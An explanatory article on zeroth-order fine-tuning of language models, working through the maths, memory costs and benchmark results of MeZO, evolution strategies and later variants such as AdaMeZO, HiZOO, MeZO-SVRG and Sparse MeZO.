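# Fine-tuning large language models without backpropagation: zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies

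## Fine-tuning, backpropagation and estimating a slope from scores

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers (usually billions) by which it multiplies its inputs. Pretraining first fits the weights to an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them, with far less data, for something narrower such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Both stages normally use backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. Backpropagation takes much more memory than running the model, and it needs an error that varies smoothly with the weights.

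Zeroth-order methods use only scores and need no backpropagation. The optimiser adds a random change to the weights, runs the changed model, records its score, and moves the weights towards the changes that helped. Researchers now fine-tune language models with two such methods, MeZO and evolution strategies (ES). Both rely on old mathematics that is short enough to work through by hand with two weights.

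Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model turns the tokens into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies by matrices of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output is a probability for every possible next token. The loss L is a single number that measures the error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. If θ is the list of all d weights, the gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of d slopes, one per weight. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size.

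### What backpropagation keeps in memory

When a layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give y, the chain rule says that the slope of the loss with respect to the weight in row i and column j is the slope with respect to y_i times x_j. The training program therefore needs x again when it works backwards through that layer. Intermediate results like x are called activations. A program that only runs the model can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a training program has to keep them for the backward pass, which reaches the first layer last. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) gives the general rule that the forward pass must store every result the gradient computation will later need.

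Activations are only part of the memory that training needs. According to *MegaTrain* (2026), each weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. Adam, the most common optimiser, adds 8 bytes per weight by keeping running averages of the gradient and its square. The total is 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for a model of 70 billion weights, of which the weights themselves take 140 GB. Activations need further memory, which grows with the number of layers, the width of the model, the length of the text and the number of texts in a batch. *A Memory Efficient Randomized Subspace Optimization Method for Training Large Language Models* (2025) broke down the memory used by a model with a billion weights and found that Adam's averages took a substantial share at small batch sizes, while activations took nearly all of it at large ones.

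*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MeZO, reports that one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory could run a model with 30 billion weights, but could fine-tune only a 2.7-billion-weight model with backpropagation and Adam. The next larger model in that family has 6.7 billion weights, which at 12 bytes each would fill the memory before any activations were stored.

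That comparison somewhat favours the alternative, since it left out known ways to save memory. Gradient checkpointing discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that this requires about 30% more computation and saves over 80% of activation memory. A program can also update each weight as soon as its gradient appears, so it never holds all the gradients at once. *BitSparse* (2026) gives a figure of 4 bytes per weight, excluding activations, for a setup that does this with Muon, an optimiser that uses less memory than Adam. Backpropagation still needs more memory than inference with these techniques, but the ratio depends heavily on how much effort engineers have put into reducing it.

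Two other techniques for saving memory are common in work on fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and trains a correction ABᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices. For an m by n matrix and a correction of rank r, this cuts the number of trainable weights from mn to r(m+n). At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix goes from 16.8 million trainable weights to 131,000. The gradients and Adam's averages shrink too, but many of the activations must still be stored. Malladi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of a 13-billion-weight model took about 12 times the memory of inference. Prefix tuning, which like LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, still took about 6 times. Quantisation stores each weight in few bits, for example as an 8-bit integer. Backpropagation needs special care with such weights, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows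 and colleagues, 2025) points out, but a method that only scores models can work directly on the data types in which the model runs.

### Learning from targets and learning from rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples that each pair a prompt with a target text. Every token of the target has its own loss, so a 300-token answer gives 300 separate corrections. The loss is smooth in the weights, so backpropagation applies directly.

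In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model answers a question by drawing tokens at random from its own probabilities, and a checker or a second model returns a reward. This is often an outcome reward, a single score for the whole answer, such as 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward can't be differentiated with respect to the weights, because drawing tokens and marking the answer are not smooth operations. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probability of the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning in one form: for each token, take the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, multiply by a coefficient, and average. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning it comes from the reward, so training makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less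 likely. Policy-gradient methods still compute the gradient by backpropagation, which uses as much memory as usual.

The coefficient in the two leading methods, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), rests on an advantage, meaning how much better an answer did than expected. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to supply the expectation at each token, and it clips the objective so that one update has no incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. The value model is typically about as large as the language model itself. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, removes it: the language model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and answer i with reward r_i receives the advantage

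Â_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

at every one of its tokens. GRPO keeps the clipping and adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Suppose one answer in eight is right. It gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven others get −0.38 each. If four of the eight are right, the advantages are +1 and −1, and if all eight score the same, the question contributes no reward signal at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers agree. Dropping the division has a price too, because it plays down the hard question that the model has just solved once.

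### A slope from two scores

One can estimate the slope of a function of one variable without calculus by evaluating the function a little to the right and a little to the left of a point, subtracting, and dividing by the distance between the two evaluations. Doing this separately for each of d weights takes 2d evaluations, or 14 billion runs per update for a model with 7 billion weights. Moving all the weights at once in a random direction avoids the need for so many runs.

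Let a toy model have two weights and the score F(θ) = 10 − (θ₁ − 3)² − (θ₂ − 3)², where higher is better. It stands at θ = (1, 2), where the score is 5 and the true gradient is (4, 2), although the optimiser has no access to that. Draw a perturbation ε from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight, say ε = (0.5, −1.2), and scale it by a noise scale σ of 0.1. The score at θ + σε = (1.05, 1.88) is 4.9431 and the score at θ − σε = (0.95, 2.12) is 5.0231. Subtracting and dividing by 2σ gives the slope along ε:

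(4.9431 − 5.0231) / 0.2 = −0.4

The estimate of the gradient is this slope times the direction, −0.4 × (0.5, −1.2) = (−0.20, 0.48). The estimate is poor and has the wrong sign for the first weight. A step of size 0.1 along it still raises the score from 5 to about 5.01, because the change in the second weight raises the score more than the change in the first lowers it. Three more directions give a better estimate.

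| Direction ε | Score at θ + σε | Score at θ − σε | Slope along ε | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.2) | 4.9431 | 5.0231 | −0.4 | (−0.20, 0.48) |
| (1.1, 0.3) | 5.4870 | 4.4870 | 5.0 | (5.50, 1.50) |
| (−0.9, 0.8) | 4.7855 | 5.1855 | −2.0 | (1.80, −1.60) |
| (−1.3, −1.0) | 4.2531 | 5.6931 | −7.2 | (9.36, 7.20) |
| Average | | | | (4.1, 1.9) |

A step of size 0.1 along the average takes the score to about 6.8. These four draws were lucky, because an average of four directions typically misses the first slope by about 3 and the second by about 2.5.

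The average approaches (4, 2) because the other weight's slope averages out of each weight's estimate. The first weight's estimate, for example, is ε₁² × 4 + ε₁ε₂ × 2. Over many draws, ε₁² averages 1 and ε₁ε₂ averages 0, so the estimate averages 4, the weight's own slope. More generally, *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2019) uses a second-order Taylor expansion to show that the curvature terms cancel between the two evaluations, so each pair yields ε(εᵀ∇F). The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of pairs.

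The noise in the estimate grows with the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues calculate that with d weights and n random directions of fixed length, the estimate's average squared length is (d + n − 1)/n times that of the true gradient. This factor is 1.25 for two weights and four directions. For 7 billion weights and 30 directions it is about 230 million, nearly all of it noise, and under the classical analysis the optimiser must shrink its steps to match. Fine-tuning works with this estimator anyway, and the reason must lie in the structure of the problem rather than in the estimator.

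### One score per direction

The one-point estimator evaluates only θ + σε, so it takes less compute than the two-point estimator in the table. It estimates the slope as F(θ + σε)ε/σ. For the first direction it gives 49.4 × (0.5, −1.2), or about (25, −59), which is far from the slope of (4, 2). The estimate is so large because the score's overall level of about 5 multiplies the random vector. Since ε averages zero, the effect of this level cancels over many samples, but it would take a very large number of them. Subtracting a baseline removes most of this effect. With the unperturbed score of 5 as the baseline, the same evaluation gives (−0.28, 0.68), close to the two-point estimate.

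With a population of N perturbed models, the one-point estimate and the update of an evolution strategy are

ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σ F(θ + σε_i) ε_i,  θ ← θ + αĝ

where the sum runs over the N models. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, explain what this estimates: the gradient of a blurred objective, the average score of all the models in a Gaussian cloud around θ. The blur is what lets the method handle rewards that jump. Imagine a single weight and a reward of 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. But if the weight sits half a noise scale below the threshold, about 31% of its perturbed copies score 1, and that percentage rises smoothly as the weight moves up. The optimiser climbs the percentage.

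### Two lines of descent, one estimator

The two-point estimate comes from engineering. James Spall published it as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992), for problems where only noisy measurements of the function are available. MeZO applies a variant of it to all the weights of a language model, with one random direction per step. Evolution strategies began at the Technical University of Berlin in 1964, where, according to Clever Algorithms, a handbook of nature-inspired methods, the students Bienert, Rechenberg and Schwefel were trying to optimise an aerodynamic design using a robot. Classical versions mutate a population and recombine its fittest members. Salimans and colleagues instead used the score-weighted average to train networks that played Atari games and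 controlled simulated robots. Sarkar and colleagues, among others, have since applied it to language models.

The two lines meet in a few symbols. To reduce noise, Salimans and colleagues evaluated mirrored pairs: for every perturbation ε in the population they also scored −ε. Let a population of N models consist of N/2 such pairs. The pair built on ε_j adds F(θ + σε_j)ε_j and F(θ − σε_j)(−ε_j) to the sum, so the ES estimate becomes

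ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σ [F(θ + σε_j) − F(θ − σε_j)] ε_j = (2/N) Σ ([F(θ + σε_j) − F(θ − σε_j)] / 2σ) ε_j

with both sums over the N/2 pairs. The right-hand side is the two-point estimate averaged over N/2 directions, exactly as in the table. On this reading MeZO is a mirrored evolution strategy with a population of two, apart from the sign that turns a loss to minimise into a score to maximise.

The identity holds for raw scores, but in practice ES users transform them. Standardising the scores across the population, as GRPO does across a group of answers, has little effect with mirrored pairs, because the mean cancels in the subtraction and the standard deviation only rescales the step. Replacing scores with their ranks, as Salimans and colleagues did, changes the step's direction, because a pair with a huge score difference may then get little more weight than a pair with a modest one.

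Mirroring is worth its second evaluation when both runs are scored on the same fixed text, but much less reliably when each run writes its own. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this on a model of 1.5 billion weights in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. On a sentiment-classification task with a fixed batch of texts, the losses at θ + σε and θ − σε had a correlation of 0.92, and their difference had 16% of the variance of a single evaluation. They then had the model write fresh answers to school mathematics problems at each of the two points. The correlation fell to 0.13 even with the same random seed on both sides, because one changed token early on changes the rest of the answer. The difference had 1.99 times the variance of a single evaluation, close to the 2 expected from unrelated scores of equal variance. With shared seeds and a noise scale ten times smaller,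 the difference had 0.82 times the variance of a single evaluation.

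## MeZO: two forward passes and one random direction

MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser, works in the setting where a mirrored pair is worth its second evaluation: both perturbed models read the same batch of fixed texts, and the score is the ordinary training loss. Each update uses one pair. If B is the batch, the estimate and the update are

ĝ = ([L(θ + σε; B) − L(θ − σε; B)] / 2σ) ε,  θ ← θ − αĝ

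The estimator is decades old. Malladi and colleagues added a way to run it without ever holding all of ε in memory.

### One update, step by step

```
repeat:
    B ← a random batch of training examples
    s ← a fresh random seed

    start the generator at s;  for each weight matrix W:
        W ← W + σ · noise(shape of W)
    L₊ ← loss on B                        (forward pass 1)

    restart the generator at s;  for each W:
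        W ← W − 2σ · noise(shape of W)
    L₋ ← loss on B                        (forward pass 2)

    restart the generator at s;  for each W:
        W ← W + σ · noise(shape of W)     (back to θ)

    g ← (L₊ − L₋) / 2σ
    restart the generator at s;  for each W:
        W ← W − α · g · noise(shape of W)
```

A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The seed is a single integer, and storing it is enough to regenerate billions of random numbers. The first block moves the model to θ + σε. Subtracting 2σε then moves it to θ − σε, and adding σε returns it to θ. The last block generates ε for the fourth time and takes a step along it.

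Suppose σ is 0.001, the value in the original experiments, and the two losses are 0.4512 and 0.4498. Then g is 0.0014 / 0.002 = 0.7. The loss rises along ε, so the update goes the other way. A weight whose random number was 2 falls by 1.4α, and one whose number was −1 rises by 0.7α. The optimiser gets only the number 0.7 from the batch, with no separate information about either weight.

Restoring the weights is slightly inexact. In the 16-bit format these models use, values near 0.1 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding and then subtracting noise can leave a weight one step away from its old value. Training still worked.

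### The memory arithmetic for 30 billion weights

OPT is a family of downloadable language models that Meta released in 2022, with up to 175 billion weights. The 30-billion-weight version takes 60 GB at 2 bytes per weight. A direct implementation of the two-point estimator would also store ε, which has one number for every weight and takes another 60 GB. The total of 120 GB exceeds the 80 GB on the graphics card that Malladi and colleagues used. Keeping a clean copy of θ to restore from would take 60 GB more.

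MeZO needs neither, because it changes the weights in place and generates the noise one matrix at a time. The largest matrix in OPT-30B is the embedding table, which turns each of about 50,000 possible tokens into a vector of 7,168 numbers. Its noise takes roughly 0.7 GB, and the program discards it before moving to the next matrix. The forward passes add little memory, because the program can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. For 16 texts of 400 tokens, one layer's output takes about 90 MB.

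Backpropagation with Adam needs 360 GB for the same model at 12 bytes per weight, before any activations. *FZOO* (2025), which introduces a faster successor to MeZO, puts the total at 633 GB, or about eight 80 GB cards. This difference in memory use is why Malladi and colleagues could fit 30 billion weights on one card with MeZO but only 2.7 billion with backpropagation. MeZO still has to hold the model's weights in memory. The next larger OPT model has 66 billion weights, which take 132 GB and therefore at least two cards.

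MeZO saves much less memory when the backpropagation setup it replaces already uses little. *Zeroth Order Fine Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces* (2025) compared the two on OPT-1.3B, using both prompt tuning, which trains only a few added input vectors, and plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Backpropagation took 11.28 GB and MeZO 6.98 GB, a ratio of 1.6. The twelvefold saving that Malladi and colleagues report is for tuning all the weights with Adam.

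### What the steps cost in time

MeZO uses less memory than backpropagation but needs more steps. On the OPT models, Malladi and colleagues ran it for 32 times as many steps as backpropagation (20,000 steps of 16 examples against 625 steps of 8). Each MeZO step takes less time, however, because it has no backward pass and avoids the traffic between GPUs that backpropagation needs once a model no longer fits on one. In *MeZO*, a summary of the work for practitioners, Malladi and Gao (2023) report that a step on OPT-30B ran more than 7 times faster than a step of standard fine-tuning and that the whole run used half as many GPU-hours (the number of GPUs times the hours they run).

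MeZO took 32 times as many steps as backpropagation, but each step took a seventh of the time on an eighth of the cards, so the run used 0.57 times the GPU-hours. It still took more than four times as long from start to finish. A laboratory with eight free cards would get its model sooner with backpropagation, while someone with a single card could not run backpropagation on this model without further engineering. *FZOO* likewise reports that zeroth-order methods usually need tens of times more steps, and much of the later work on zeroth-order optimisers tries to close this gap.

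### The 2023 experiments

Malladi and colleagues tested two kinds of model. RoBERTa-large, with 350 million weights, learned in pretraining to fill in masked words. The OPT models, like today's chat models, learned to predict the next token.

The RoBERTa-large experiments all used classification tasks, with either 16 or 512 training examples per class. MeZO ran for 100,000 steps and backpropagation for 1,000. With 512 examples per class, MeZO reached 93.3% accuracy on SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and backpropagation reached 93.9%. The gap was larger on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MeZO reached 83.0% there and backpropagation 88.7%.

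The main test used OPT-13B on eleven tasks covering classification, multiple choice and short written answers, with 1,000 training examples for most tasks. Malladi and colleagues ran three versions of MeZO, which changed all the weights, only a LoRA correction, or only a trained prefix. The other low-memory option was in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts worked examples in the prompt, in this case 32. Scores are in percent. The first nine tasks are scored by accuracy and the last two by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

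| Task | What the model must do | Untuned | In-context | MeZO, all weights | MeZO, best of three | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge a film review | 58.8 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| RTE | Say whether one text implies another | 59.6 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| CB | Say whether a speaker accepts a claim | 46.4 | 57.1 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 59.0 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
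| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 38.5 | 39.4 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| WiC | Say whether a word keeps its meaning | 55.0 | 50.5 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| MultiRC | Check answers against several sentences | 46.9 | 53.1 | 60.1 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| COPA | Choose a cause or an effect | 80.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a name in a news story | 81.2 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
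| SQuAD | Answer a question from a paragraph | 46.2 | 75.9 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| DROP | Answer with counting or arithmetic | 14.6 | 29.6 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 31.3 |

Malladi and Gao report that MeZO performs within one point of fine-tuning on 7 of the 11 tasks. That count is right, but it uses the best of MeZO's three versions on each task. The version that tunes all the weights comes within one point on six.

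Two of the seven tasks, COPA and ReCoRD, are weak evidence that MeZO comes close to successful fine-tuning, because backpropagation left the model worse than before tuning. MeZO raised the score by 8 points on COPA and by half a point on ReCoRD. The results on SST-2, WSC and SQuAD are persuasive because backpropagation raised the scores a great deal and MeZO gained nearly as much. The SQuAD result is the most impressive, since the model has to write its answer. On CB, WiC and MultiRC, MeZO fell 7 to 14 points short of backpropagation even at its best.

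When it tuned all the weights, MeZO beat in-context learning on every task except ReCoRD, though it used about 1,000 examples and in-context learning used 32. Linear probing, which freezes the model and fits a simple classifier to its internal features, also needs little memory. It scored 93.4% on SST-2, 68.6% on RTE and 63.5% on MultiRC, all higher than full-weight MeZO. But it did very poorly on SQuAD, which requires written answers, scoring 3.7.

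Malladi and colleagues then applied MeZO to OPT-30B and OPT-66B on six of the tasks, with no backpropagation run for comparison. On OPT-66B, MeZO scored 93.6% on SST-2 against 89.3% for in-context learning, and 85.0 on SQuAD against 81.3. The step counts are more informative than these scores because, contrary to the classical analysis, they did not grow with the number of weights. The same 20,000 steps were enough for OPT-13B and OPT-66B, while the far smaller RoBERTa-large had received 100,000.

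These results are dated, since the models are from 2019 and 2022 and most of the tasks require a single word or a choice between options. They show that the method works at this scale, but not whether it works for long chains of reasoning.

### Why MeZO needs a prompt

All of these experiments put each example into a prompt template. For SST-2, the input was the review followed by "It was", and the program compared the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" as the next word. Standard fine-tuning of a classifier often uses no template and instead adds a new output layer that produces one number per class.

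Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO without a prompt on RoBERTa classification tasks. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 51.9% on SST-2, from 65.1% to 34.8% on SNLI, and from 66.7% to 19.5% on TREC, which sorts questions into six types. Random guessing among two, three and six equally common classes would score 50%, 33% and 17%, so MeZO learned almost nothing without the prompt.

Malladi and Gao attribute this to the similarity between a prompted task and pretraining. When a review is followed by "It was", the model has to complete a sentence, which it already does well, and its probabilities for "great" and "terrible" already tend to favor the correct word. Tuning then has to make only a modest adjustment, and many random directions affect it. The explanation fits the numbers, although the ablation alone doesn't prove it. Malladi and Gao say that a prompt as simple as ending the input with "Answer:"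 is enough.

For the same reason, they advise against using MeZO to train a model from scratch or for any task that adds untrained weights, such as a classification layer. They also advise against it for very small models, where backpropagation is practical and converges much faster. A prompt may not always be necessary. Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024) report in *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that a version with a less noisy gradient estimate works without task-specific prompts.

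### Optimising accuracy directly

Developers normally train on the loss in the hope of improving accuracy, but MeZO can optimize accuracy directly. Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with 512 examples per class.

| Task | Classes | Untuned | Backpropagation on the loss | MeZO on the loss | MeZO on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 79.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 35.5 | 55.9 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
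| SNLI | 3 | 50.2 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| TREC | 6 | 32.0 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 68.6 |

Optimising accuracy directly raised every score well above the untuned model's, but it did worse than optimising the loss on all four tasks, even though the models were scored on accuracy. On SQuAD, OPT-13B tuned with MeZO reached an F1 of 78.5 when trained on F1 and 84.7 when trained on the loss.

A likely reason is that accuracy on a batch of 64 examples can only change in jumps of 1.6 percentage points. If the two perturbed models get the same number of examples right, the difference is zero and the step leaves the weights unchanged, even if one model was much closer to getting the remaining examples right. The loss does reflect those smaller improvements, so these results give no reason to abandon a smooth loss where one exists. Being able to use any score matters more when there is no good smooth substitute,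 as with a reward for a whole answer.

### One number per step

On OPT-13B, a step of backpropagation computes 13 billion slopes of the loss on the batch, one per weight, while a step of MeZO estimates a single slope along a random direction. Over a run of 20,000 steps, the training data therefore affects the weights only through 20,000 numbers.

A fine-tuned model takes almost no extra space to store, because anyone with the original model can replay the run from the lists of seeds and slopes. Malladi and Gao report that this record takes under 0.1 MB for a 66-billion-weight model, compared with 38 MB for a LoRA correction. The smaller figure is about the size of 20,000 slopes at 4 bytes each, assuming the seeds follow a simple rule, such as the step number, and don't need to be stored. Replaying the run takes a lot of computation, since every step requires regenerating 66 billion random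 numbers.

MeZO's random direction also helps with privacy. Differentially private training adds enough noise to each update that nobody can tell from the finished model whether any one example was in the training data. With backpropagation, this requires noise on every slope in the gradient. MeZO's direction doesn't depend on the data, so only the slope along it can leak information. *Private Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-Order Optimization* introduces DP-ZO, which adds the noise only to that slope.

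Malladi and Gao also proposed MeZO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning, with human preferences or a reward model supplying the score. Their 2023 experiments support this only slightly, because their one test with written answers and a non-differentiable score was on SQuAD, where answers are usually a few words long. When each perturbed model writes its own long answer, the mirrored pair loses most of the advantage it has on fixed texts.

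## Optimisers that reduce MeZO's noise

Even on fixed texts, where the mirrored pair works best, one random direction among billions gives a very noisy estimate. In *Sparse MeZO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) computed updates from 16 training examples and checked the loss on those and 16 others. An update lowered the loss on its own examples about 90% of the time, but on the others only about half the time. MeZO still learns, so its updates must help slightly on average, but it has to take very small steps. On RTE, doubling the step size from 0.000001 to 0.000002 made MeZO's training diverge, while backpropagation did not diverge at the larger size.

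MeZO also uses the same step size for every weight. For example, if the loss is 100x² + y², where x and y are weights, a step size of 0.01 or more keeps x bouncing back and forth across its minimum, even with exact gradients. At 0.005, x reaches its minimum in one step, but y covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 230 steps to get 90% of the way. Dividing each weight's slope by its own curvature would bring both weights to the minimum in one step.

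### Rebuilding Adam's averages from seeds

Of Adam's two running averages, the average of recent slopes, m, smooths out noise (this is momentum). Adam divides it by the square root of the average squared slope, v, to give each weight its own scale. Storing both would triple MeZO's memory, from 60 GB to 180 GB on OPT-30B. Cai, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *AdaMeZO*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, rebuild them instead. The program keeps only the seeds and slopes g of the last h steps, usually ten, regenerates their random vectors, and computes

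m = Σ β₁ᵏ g₍ₜ₋ₖ₎ ε₍ₜ₋ₖ₎,  v = Σ β₂ᵏ g²₍ₜ₋ₖ₎ ε²₍ₜ₋ₖ₎,  θ ← θ − α m / √(v + δ)

The sums run over k from 0 to h − 1. The constants β₁ = 0.7 and β₂ = 0.9 set how fast the influence of old steps fades, and δ prevents division by zero.

Because of the division, the program needs the complete v for a weight before it can change that weight, so it can't apply the ten vectors one after another. AdaMeZO instead works one layer at a time. It regenerates that layer's part of all ten vectors, updates the layer and discards the averages. Restarting the random generator from a seed would always lead back to the first layer, so the program also saves the generator's internal state at each layer boundary, which requires storing only a few numbers. On OPT-1.3B, AdaMeZO used 7% more memory than MeZO.

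On SST-2, AdaMeZO reached MeZO's final loss with about 70% fewer forward passes. Regenerating the old vectors lengthens each step, from 0.21 seconds to 0.31 on OPT-1.3B, which reduces the time saving to about 55%. The real saving is probably smaller, because Cai and colleagues timed the method with five past steps but ran the SST-2 test with ten. They also tested a version of MeZO with its step size adjusted so that it travelled further than AdaMeZO. On LLaMA-7B, that adjustment alone gained 1.6 points, compared with 4.2 for AdaMeZO.

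It is doubtful that v gives each weight its own scale. MeZO's estimate for weight i is the shared slope times ε_i. Averaged over random directions, the square of that estimate is the sum of all the weights' squared slopes plus twice the weight's own squared slope. For the loss 100x² + y² at x = −1 and y = 1, the true squared slopes are 40,000 and 4, but the averages are 120,004 and 40,012, so the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 3. With a billion weights, the shared sum is far larger than any one weight's own term, and ten steps are far too few to average out the randomness in ε_i². v therefore mostly measures how steep the loss is overall.

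Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their second average, v, is inaccurate, and their test on OPT-1.3B is consistent with this. MeZO scored 73.3 on SQuAD, momentum alone raised that to 75.6, and adding v raised it to 76.1. Their scores for momentum alone are identical to those for a different setting on all three tasks, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

### Scaling by curvature

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Fine-Tuning without Pain for LLMs*, introduced HiZOO, which estimates curvature with a third forward pass at the unperturbed weights. If L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the two sides and L₀ is the loss in the middle, then L₊ + L₋ − 2L₀ is zero on a straight slope and positive in a valley. HiZOO keeps a curvature estimate h_i for every weight, starting at 1, and at each step computes

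h_i ← (1 − β) h_i + β |(L₊ + L₋ − 2L₀) / 2σ²| h_i ε_i²
θ_i ← θ_i − α [(L₊ − L₋) / 2σ] ε_i / √h_i

where β sets how fast old estimates fade. It also divides the perturbation of each weight by √h_i, so a weight with high curvature gets both a smaller perturbation and a smaller step.

Storing h roughly doubles the memory. A variant called HiZOO-L reduces the increase to 12% over MeZO by storing one row and one column of numbers per weight matrix instead of the full table. Each step takes about 1.4 times as long as a MeZO step. Zhao and colleagues report that HiZOO trained 8 times faster than MeZO on SST-2 and 4 times faster on MNLI, another task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On OPT-66B with prefix tuning, HiZOO raised the average over four tasks from 69.0% to 71.7%.

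Like AdaMeZO, HiZOO has trouble distinguishing between weights, because it uses a single curvature measurement for all of them. The derivation multiplies that measurement by ε_i² − 1, where the −1 makes the other weights' curvature cancel on average, but the published algorithm omits the −1. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of optimisers on SST-2 and COPA, Adam-style scaling with fully stored averages scored 86.1%, against 88.4% for plain zeroth-order descent.

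The HiZOO paper's main comparison on larger models leaves out SQuAD and DROP, the two tasks with written answers. *FZOO*, which shares several authors with the HiZOO paper, includes them. On OPT-13B, HiZOO-L scored 63.6 on SQuAD, compared with 84.7 for MeZO, and its average over all eleven tasks was below MeZO's. Cai and colleagues found a worse result on LLaMA-7B, where HiZOO scored 21.3 on SQuAD and the untuned model scored 58.6, but HiZOO scored 83.5 in their OPT-13B run. Faulty code may explain some of this, since *Harmony in Divergence* (2025) reports several bugs in HiZOO's released code, including numerical overflows in the curvature calculation.

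Newer methods also rescale updates by curvature but estimate it differently. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *PaZO*, prove that zeroth-order gradient descent can't reach the ideal convergence rate without some rescaling of this kind. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) argues that using one curvature number per weight ignores how groups of weights interact, and approximates the full matrix of second derivatives instead.

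### Correcting each batch against an anchor

The choice of training examples adds noise on top of the choice of direction. Gautam and colleagues reduce it with MeZO-SVRG, which adapts a standard technique called stochastic variance-reduced gradient. Every q steps the program saves a copy of the weights, the anchor θ̄, and estimates the gradient there from the whole training set. On the steps in between it uses

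θ ← θ − α [ĝ(θ; B) − ĝ(θ̄; B) + ĝ(θ̄; all examples)]

An unrepresentative batch B distorts the first two estimates in similar ways, so much of the distortion cancels in the subtraction. The anchor and its gradient estimate each need as much memory as the model's weights. An ordinary step takes four forward passes, and each new anchor needs two passes over all the training examples, or over a large sample of them. The full-data estimate still uses one random direction, so this method does little to reduce the noise that comes from having billions of weights. Gautam and colleagues' convergence bound also grows with the number of weights.

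They tested the method mainly without prompts, where plain MeZO barely learns. With 512 training examples, RoBERTa-large reached 84% on SST-2 with their method and 56% with MeZO. A prompt helps more than the anchor. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, plain MeZO with a prompt reached 90.5% on the same model and task from 16 examples per class. The anchor did save time, as OPT-2.7B matched MeZO's best accuracy on SST-2 in 25 GPU-hours, compared with 48 for MeZO.

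### Perturbing only the small weights

Liu and colleagues found that noise does more damage in large weights than in small ones. After a MeZO run had started to lose accuracy, they continued it with only the largest 20% of the weights or only the smallest 20%. Training the small weights recovered the lost accuracy and then improved on it. Their optimiser, Sparse MeZO, therefore replaces ε with

ε̂_i = ε_i if |θ_i| is below its layer's threshold, and 0 otherwise

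and otherwise follows MeZO's rule. The program sets the thresholds before training, and leaving between half and four fifths of the weights alone worked best.

MeZO adds noise to the weights and later subtracts it. This fails when a threshold determines which weights receive noise, because the noise can push a weight across the threshold and change the selection. Liu and colleagues leave the stored weights unchanged and add noise, masked to the selected weights, during each layer's forward pass. Tuning LLaMA-7B this way took 14.6 GB of memory, the same as MeZO, while keeping a second copy of the weights took 28.3 GB.

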